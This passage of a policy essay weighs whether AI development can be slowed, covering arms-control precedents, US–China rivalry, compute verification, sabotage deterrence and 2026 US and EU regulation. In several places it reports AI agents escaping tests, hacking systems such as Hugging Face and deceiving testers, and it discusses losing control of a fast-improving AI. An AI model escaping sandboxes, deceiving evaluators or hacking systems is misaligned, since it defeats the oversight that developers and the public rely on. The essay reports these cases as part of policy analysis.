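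| NPT, 1968 | A few dozen countries able to build a bomb | Partly, with inspectors | Large | Nine nuclear powers today |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Two superpowers | Hardly at all | Disputed | Massive Soviet cheating |
| Montreal, 1987 | A few chemical producers | Yes, in the air | Small once substitutes existed | CFCs almost gone |
| New START, 2010 | Two nuclear powers | Mostly, by satellite and inspections | Small | Largely kept, then expired |

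The best-supported explanation for why states kept some agreements and broke others is whether rivals could see violations. States committed few large violations where rivals could see them, and the worst cheating took place where rivals could see almost nothing. Coe and Vaynman's theory gives a reason for this pattern, which makes coincidence less likely.

An agreement is easier to negotiate when only a few parties matter, but the ban on biological weapons failed even though it depended mainly on two superpowers. An agreement can also fail when the weapon seems to be of little use. The Americans thought biological weapons added little to their nuclear arsenal, while Soviet leaders thought them worth an enormous secret programme. An agreement depends on what each government believes it can gain, which its rival may not know.

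States found it easier to give up a technology when they had a substitute, but the substitutes were not always harmless. Navies that stopped building battleships built cruisers and carriers, and governments that stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air tested them underground, so both arms races continued in a different form. The chemicals that replaced CFCs do much less damage to the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce one major group of these.

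These cases can't support precise rules. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, but the table has only six agreements. Some of the same countries appear in nearly all of them, so the cases aren't independent. Historians also judge how tempting it was to cheat after they know who cheated. Coe and Vaynman's evidence covers arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but it comes from only three periods of rivalry. A list of treaties also leaves out the many times rivals never signed one.

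The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their aims, and complains that the United States keeps observing treaties long after its opponents have stopped. Japan's exit and the Soviet biological programme support this view. Under the INF Treaty, however, the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles, including its newest medium-range ones, though by then its leaders wanted better relations with the West.

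Most of these agreements restrained governments, which could save money by no longer spending it on weapons. The Montreal Protocol was the only one that mainly restrained companies earning money from the banned product, and the largest of those companies had good reason to expect higher profits from selling its replacement.

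## Does rivalry between the United States and China rule out restraint?

An agreement to restrain AI would depend mainly on the American and Chinese governments. Many American politicians think the United States shouldn't restrain even its own companies, because a country that slows down alone lets the other get ahead.

### The case for staying ahead

Vice President J. D. Vance has warned that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. Arbel and Tokson quote him and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere.

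Technology executives and investors have promoted the same argument. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that this argument serves the industry, which would otherwise face more regulation.

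The argument could still be right. Dario Amodei, who wants more regulation, told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would "just jump ahead and beat us" if America slowed down. In his September essay, he concluded that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed by more, he wrote, Chinese projects could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps dominate democracies with AI-driven drones.

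Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes this passage and asks what the leading country would be ahead in. A country with the best model still needs factories, minerals, energy and engineers to produce drones, and its rival may use AI in more factories.

### How much time does the lead allow?

*As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 39 points, or 2.7 percent, ahead of the best Chinese one in March. The points come from a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the gap had earlier shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so by 2026 it had stopped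 closing.

A model's popularity is a poor measure of its ability to do hard technical work. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses benchmark scores instead, and estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both estimates leave out the stronger models that the leading companies have not released.

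The gap in compute is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same work by three quarters each year, a developer with 7 percent of the leader's compute would need almost two years to repeat the leader's work, but Chinese developers need only months.

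The comparison covers only two sites, not the two countries as a whole, and a leader may use only part of its compute to train one model. A developer that is behind can also catch up by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges of this kind to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

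If the American lead is three months, American developers could work at half speed for six months before their Chinese rivals caught up. This would delay American progress by three months, while Amodei wants a year or two. But the calculation assumes that Chinese developers maintain their speed. If half of their progress came from copying American work, halving the American speed would slow Chinese developers by a quarter. The lead would then last a year, and the delay would be six months.

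Nobody knows how much of China's progress in AI comes from copying American models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that distillation helps Chinese laboratories "stay right on our heels", which implies that copying matters a good deal. People who complain about this copying therefore can't assume that China would keep advancing at the same speed if the United States slowed down.

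Even a short lead allows time for precautions that take days. Anthropic announced in November that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. If it trained four models a year and each wait delayed it by the full 14 days, a three-month lead would last more than a year and a half.

### Would the winner win anything lasting?

Arbel and Tokson deny that AI competition has a finish line. They argue that a country could make its lead permanent only by using it to disable its rival. For the United States, that would mean conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who mean this by "winning" should tell the public.

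The evidence that leads are short also makes falling behind less frightening. If Chinese developers can catch up in months, American developers could presumably do the same. This may not hold if AI speeds up its own development. In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this process, so that a rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. By September, however, Amodei believed that AI's help in building its successors had made progress drastically faster, which makes a lasting lead harder to rule out.

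Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. Deregulation would help only if American leads lasted, regulation slowed companies a great deal, and the extra speed made the country safer. Abiri disputes all three conditions and argues that when countries abandon safeguards to outrun each other, they all become more vulnerable, for instance to terrorists who use AI to design biological weapons.

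Abiri's weakest reply is that good regulation often speeds up innovation. Drug regulation slowed drug companies considerably, and a rule meant to control the pace of AI has failed if it slows nobody. Abiri argues more convincingly that a country without safeguards endangers itself, whatever its rival does. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company, and China was not involved.

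### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind racing are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to build superintelligence first believe that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, the system would have to improve too fast for others to keep up and be able to defeat a nuclear power's deterrent.

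An AI that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower America's if its developers lost control of it, and they would be most likely to lose control while it was improving very fast. China would also have a reason to attack an American project to build it before the project was complete. If the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the AI would have enormous power over their own country.

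Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. As in the security dilemma, each will race only if it expects the other to.

Which of the two applies depends on how likely a disaster is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. Let x be the chance that a race ends in disaster for everyone, whether one country races or both do. If a disaster is worth 0, the United States might value the outcomes as follows.

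| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3 | 1 × (1 − x) |
| **The United States races** | 4 × (1 − x) | 2 × (1 − x) |

If China holds back, the United States is better off holding back too only if x, the risk of disaster, is above 25 percent. A president who puts the risk at 10 percent therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 40 percent faces a trust dilemma. Someone who favors racing can accept everything Katzke and Futerman write about how bad the disaster would be and still think it unlikely.

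Even in a trust dilemma, the United States has to guess what China will do. If p is the chance that China holds back and x is the chance that racing ends in disaster, American restraint is the better choice when p is above (1 − x)/(3x). When x is 40 percent, p must be above 50 percent. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that on 6 December Amodei called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low", "but we should try". If "very low" means 10 percent, the United States should hold back alone only if racing has more than a 77 percent chance of ending in disaster.

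The values in the table are invented, but they illustrate why Amodei opposes a pause by the United States alone while supporting a joint one. Under an agreement that both countries can check, each holds back only while it can see the other doing the same, so neither has to guess much about what the other is doing.

### Can one country slow another?

Amodei considers a slowdown by democracies more realistic than a global pause. They would use export controls and better security to hold China back while they slowed down, and China would restrain itself because AI threatens the Communist Party. The United States has been testing export controls since October 2022, when it banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them.

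Companies soon found ways around the ban. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions in China that exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained the model behind its first reasoning system on about 2,000 of these. The United States banned them in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 it said it would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for 25 percent. Amodei said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In November 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions again, just before a summit with China, according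 to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Smuggling weakens the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that the controls would work only if the government closed loopholes such as smuggling through third countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres without importing any.

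Huawei has become China's main domestic supplier of AI chips. In December DeepSeek said Huawei's newest chips already handled a substantial share of the traffic for one of its models. But Epoch AI notes that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best ones use more energy for the same work. The export controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and in 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20.

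The controls have probably greatly reduced China's computing power. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimated that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted H200 sales could cut that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

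The effect on the quality of Chinese models is much less certain. They are only months behind American models, and nobody knows how good they would have been without the ban. A shortage of compute may matter more in future, because a company that uses AI to do its research needs enough chips to run thousands of copies of it at once.

Chip controls may also make an agreement less likely. Amodei's September essay called for stricter controls on chips and eventual cooperation with China. The Chinese commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ..." (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

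The complaint is partly right, but restrictions can also be used in bargaining. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposed that countries which regulate their own AI should share its benefits and keep chips from those that refuse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. China would gain less from such a deal as Huawei's chips improved, so the United States would have to offer it soon.

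### How China restrains its own companies

The Chinese government can stop a profitable business. In November 2020 it halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history at the time.

Since 2023, companies have had to pass a government review before offering an AI chatbot to the Chinese public. The rules cover safety but also require answers that respect "core socialist values". They don't apply to systems that a company uses only for its own research, and Hajdari notes that they don't extend to changes made after release. According to industry observers she cites, many Chinese laboratories lack the compute for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability. The review therefore controls what the public can use, like the release approvals proposed in the United States, but hardly affects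 how fast companies develop new systems.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a report on AsiaOne, explains that companies would need permission to install restricted models abroad but not to let foreigners use them through a website or app. Technology already released as open source would be exempt. The controls may limit misuse and copying, but they would not limit what Chinese companies can build at home.

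China has also founded an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which President Xi Jinping launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, but not the United States, Britain or the EU. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and praised open-source AI. The organisation's main purpose seems to be to spread the technology. It would give China a forum for proposing common limits, but Hajdari saw no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down.

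China might still have its own reasons for restraint. The Chinese Communist Party checks chatbots for disloyal answers, so it has reason to fear AI agents that nobody controls. China's economic plans also emphasize using AI throughout industry, which doesn't require reaching superintelligence first. American politicians may therefore be racing toward a goal that China's leaders don't fully share, though outsiders can't be sure what those leaders are planning.

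### What the presidents wrote down

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the White House in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House announced it as a hotline for reporting incidents, along with plans for further talks. A hotline could keep a government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

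About a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). At Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that guardrails were needed but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America did not find this promise in any written statement released after the talks. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had included a narrower promise in their official summaries that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

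Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about joint rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation. This is weak evidence that China would accept real limits, because the country that is behind has more to gain from a freeze and gives up nothing by proposing one that the other side is sure to refuse.

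Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, thinks neither government can accept an enforceable agreement now. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it sees little reason to bind them by treaty. China can't accept outsiders inspecting its confidential models. Chatham House expects serious international rules to come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating.

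### What inspectors could check

In July the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked the American government to support tools for checking compliance with an agreement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that these "verification technologies" would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. The tools vary a good deal in how much they could reveal.

| What an agreement might limit | How inspectors could check | How a country could cheat |
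|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Manufacturers' records, serial numbers and visits | Smuggle chips or make them secretly |
| Large data centres | Satellite pictures, power lines and cooling | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| Size of a training run | Records stored by the chips | Use undeclared chips |
| Share of compute used for research | Auditors inside the company | Disguise research as customer service |
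| New algorithms | Hardly any way | Keep them secret |

A large data centre is hard to hide. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips and their cooling need about 150 megawatts, enough for a fair-sized town. But a country could train a model with 10^25 calculations, the threshold ControlAI proposes for licences, on 3,000 of these chips in a little over three months. They would use less than 5 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. If smugglers really can move 140,000 chips in a year, they could easily supply another 3,000.

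Declared chips are easier to monitor. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips fit the record. If a company used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of those chips 95 percent of the time. Sampling can't detect chips that the inspectors don't know about.

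The snapshots contain the secrets China doesn't want outsiders to see. Engineers would have to design equipment that shows inspectors only whether a run broke the rules, as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory did for missiles. Both countries would also have to trust that equipment. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, after American legislators proposed that exported chips report their location. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports a bill of this kind, the Chip Security Act.

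Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. In 2026, however, the same companies, data centres and models served paying customers and helped to build the next generation of models.

Under Coe and Vaynman's formula, an agreement to stop completely would need almost perfect detection of cheating, because AI can improve a great deal within a year. An agreement to go somewhat slower would leave both countries with strong models and large stocks of chips, so a country that cheated would gain less and weaker checks could be enough.

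Verification tools will take time to develop, so there is reason to start before either government wants a limit. IFP recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification and write joint guidelines on fast-improving AI. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues for using the talks to explore pacing AI development. Neither government would have to slow its AI development to do this.

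### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain a race without an agreement. Wang had placed his advertisement about winning the AI war less than two months earlier. Under their proposal, a country that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Each country would know this and so avoid seeking such power. The three men called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argued that it already describes relations between the great powers.

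The proposal accounts for the danger that China may try to stop America from winning, which many supporters of racing ignore. Katzke and Futerman cite the same danger as a reason not to race. But nuclear deterrence works because an attack is unmistakable and retaliation comes afterwards. A government that relied on sabotage would have to act beforehand, on its own judgement of how close a rival's research was to success. It could act too early and start a war over an ordinary product, or too late, when copies of the model might already be elsewhere.

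Publishing clear limits in advance would make such mistakes less likely, and so would letting each side see enough of the other's work to check that it stayed within those limits. A country that relies on threats therefore needs much of the information that an arms control agreement would provide, but without an agreement it would have to get that information from spies.

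## Have governments slowed AI development so far?

The United States and China can each regulate companies at home without the other's consent, and other governments can regulate what companies sell on their territory. By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws on the most capable AI models, and six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. The clearest delays came from federal orders about particular models, which held up releases for only weeks.

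| Measure | Main requirement | Does it limit speed? | Effect on speed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | No | None shown |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | No | Not yet in force |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | No | Not yet in force |
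| Federal orders, summer 2026 | Suspend or postpone a particular model | Releases only | Delays of weeks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | No | None shown |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for large models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks | Only if regulators restrict a model | None shown |

### Three state laws on one template

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of what it can do and what their risk assessments found. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident,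 or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Unlike SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown switch or any particular tests, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

A company can do all this without slowing down, because it sets its own safety standard. SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow the plans they publish, but a company may change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California therefore couldn't have stopped Anthropic in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to halt training.

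The penalties are also small. A violation costs at most $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

California requires companies to publish a report before release only for models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and that threshold may already be out of date. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less open company might not have to.

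New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. It would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The final act follows California's approach, without the ban and with a maximum fine of $3 million. Legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence," according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

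Illinois restored the audits in July 2026. From 2028, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must pay an independent auditor to check each year whether it follows its own safety plan (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). The auditor couldn't object that the plan itself was too weak.

### Attempts to override the states

AI companies complain that they can't follow fifty different sets of rules. For frontier models, this complaint is weak so far because the three laws are similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one "core regulatory template."

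Congress has nevertheless tried several times to replace state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding these laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

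Obernolte's FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would replace the state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports with federal duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the state laws would still be overridden, and companies would have no transparency duties at all.

Overriding the three laws would hardly speed up AI development, because the laws don't slow it. A federal law could even restrain companies more than the state laws it replaced. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a draft that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bill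 before the November elections.

### Federal orders without a federal law

Federal officials held up Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, although Congress had passed no law on frontier models. It is fairly clear that the models would otherwise have been on sale, since the companies were already selling them or about to.

These interventions followed no published standard. Executive Order 14409 had set up only a voluntary system, in which companies may submit a model for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes an August letter in which five senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. A company that can't tell what will trigger an order has little reason to design its models to avoid one.

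The orders also came after the models had been trained. They cost Anthropic and OpenAI some revenue, but neither company is publicly known to have postponed its next model as a result. In the two-firm race described earlier, even a year-long approval process delayed the discovery by only two weeks, so a suspension of a few weeks should make almost no difference.

### The accord and the bill that failed the same day

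On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, and the chip designer Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for ensuring that any problems are fixed.

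The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the same day he promised not to "stifle" AI, while Amodei called the accord only "a start."

In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

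Gan applied his race model to the accord and concluded that it won't slow development. In the model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes at least this much hazard:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly interest rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. With three laboratories, a monthly interest rate of 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the total is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent, as given earlier. Hiring an auditor changes none of these numbers, so the laboratories still race.

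Audits could still make the race less dangerous. Suppose they lead every laboratory to double the share of its compute used for safety, from 5 to 10 percent. In Gan's model the laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50 to 59 percent, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the chance would fall to 66 percent, or to 63 percent if the laboratories didn't speed up in response. A government that cares about danger rather than speed might be content with either result, though both are far above the 6 percent that Gan finds under a common rule on speed.

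The model also leaves out what may happen when an auditor finds something serious. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and a bad report from an outside auditor could lead a board to do the same. This would delay only one release, and the board would have to choose to act, because the accord doesn't give auditors the power to stop anything. The companies also don't have to publish the results, so audits can do less to assure rivals that it is safe to slow down.

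Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made federal review compulsory by law instead of relying on promises. He used a procedure that fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The failure therefore doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

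Compulsory review can also be weak. Another of Warner's bills, the Secure AI Act, would give the National Security Agency access to a new frontier model at least 21 days before release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the developer wouldn't need approval or have to fix any problems the agency found. A developer that handed over each model as soon as it was ready would be delayed by three weeks at most.

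### Anthropic's own draft

In June, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block a model that failed independent tests. But a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which *Politico* published on 16 October, would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough."

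The court requirement protects companies from officials who might misuse a power to block models, a reasonable concern after the summer's unexplained orders. But before a first catastrophe, hardly anyone could prove that one was imminent. A court might still refuse to block a model that had deceived its testers or broken out of a sandbox. A power the government could use only with such proof would do little to slow development.

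Congress may become more willing to act on AI in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto any bill.

### What Europe can do

The EU's AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers. Since August 2025, companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU have had to document how they trained them. If training a model took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model could do serious harm on a large scale. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

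The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can examine a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For Anthropic, the higher limit is 3 percent, which is about 11 days' revenue.

The EU has meanwhile postponed other parts of the law. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were due in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices will start in August 2028. The delay gives businesses longer to prepare but has little to do with the frontier race, because these rules concern how people use AI rather than how fast developers improve it.

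The Commission may soon test its new powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a *Bloomberg* report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests, since it exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. If they are right, the EU can punish a company for selling a dangerous model but not for an accident that happens during development.

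### Products that reached Europe late

Several AI products came out in the EU months after their American launch.

| Product | American launch | EU launch | Delay | European law involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None named |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
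| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months | None named |

Meta has also withheld some models altogether. Its licences for several Llama models that can interpret images exclude companies based in the EU.

These delays are evidence that European law affects when people can use a product, but poor evidence about the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only after all five products had arrived. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation. Apple, for example, was fighting the EU's competition rules when it said that those rules had forced it to hold back its AI features. Some launches may have been late simply because the company wanted to start with its largest market or didn't have enough computing power for everyone.

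In each case the company had already built the product and was selling it elsewhere, so a late European launch can slow development only by reducing the profit from it. If Europe accounts for a fifth of that profit and its share arrives six months late, then at 5 percent interest the total loses about 0.5 percent of its value, which a developer would hardly notice.

### Is AI advancing more slowly?

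Most measures show AI progress continuing or accelerating in 2026, which suggests that regulation has not slowed it a great deal. In July 2025, the best AI systems could solve about 5 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that models' efficiency at choosing experiments in AI research had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a period in which California's law took effect.

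The intervals between major versions haven't grown either.

| Company | Earlier interval | Latest interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-5: 29 months | GPT-5 to GPT-6: under 14 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 to Claude 4: 15 months | Claude 4 to Claude Fable 5: 13 months |
| Google | Gemini 2 to Gemini 3: 11 months | Gemini 3 to Gemini 4: 11 months at most |

These intervals are only a rough guide, because a company can call any model it likes a new generation.

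In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of capability had been rising steadily, with no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment (Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither describes a slowdown.

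OpenAI is the exception, since it says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But it set those requirements itself, perhaps partly out of fear of future laws.

Steady growth in compute is a poor sign of how fast AI is advancing. Kaplan wrote in his December post that better algorithms, more than additional compute, had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, if a model needs 10^27 calculations today, an equally capable one will need fewer than 10^26 in about 15 months, which would put it below California's threshold. A government that wants to know whether AI is slowing down therefore has to measure what models can do. But a test is no longer useful for this once models can solve nearly all of its problems, as has happened with FrontierMath.

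### Why nobody can say how fast AI would have gone

AI progress could have been rapid in 2026 and still slower than it would have been without regulation. Measuring the difference would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced with no rules.

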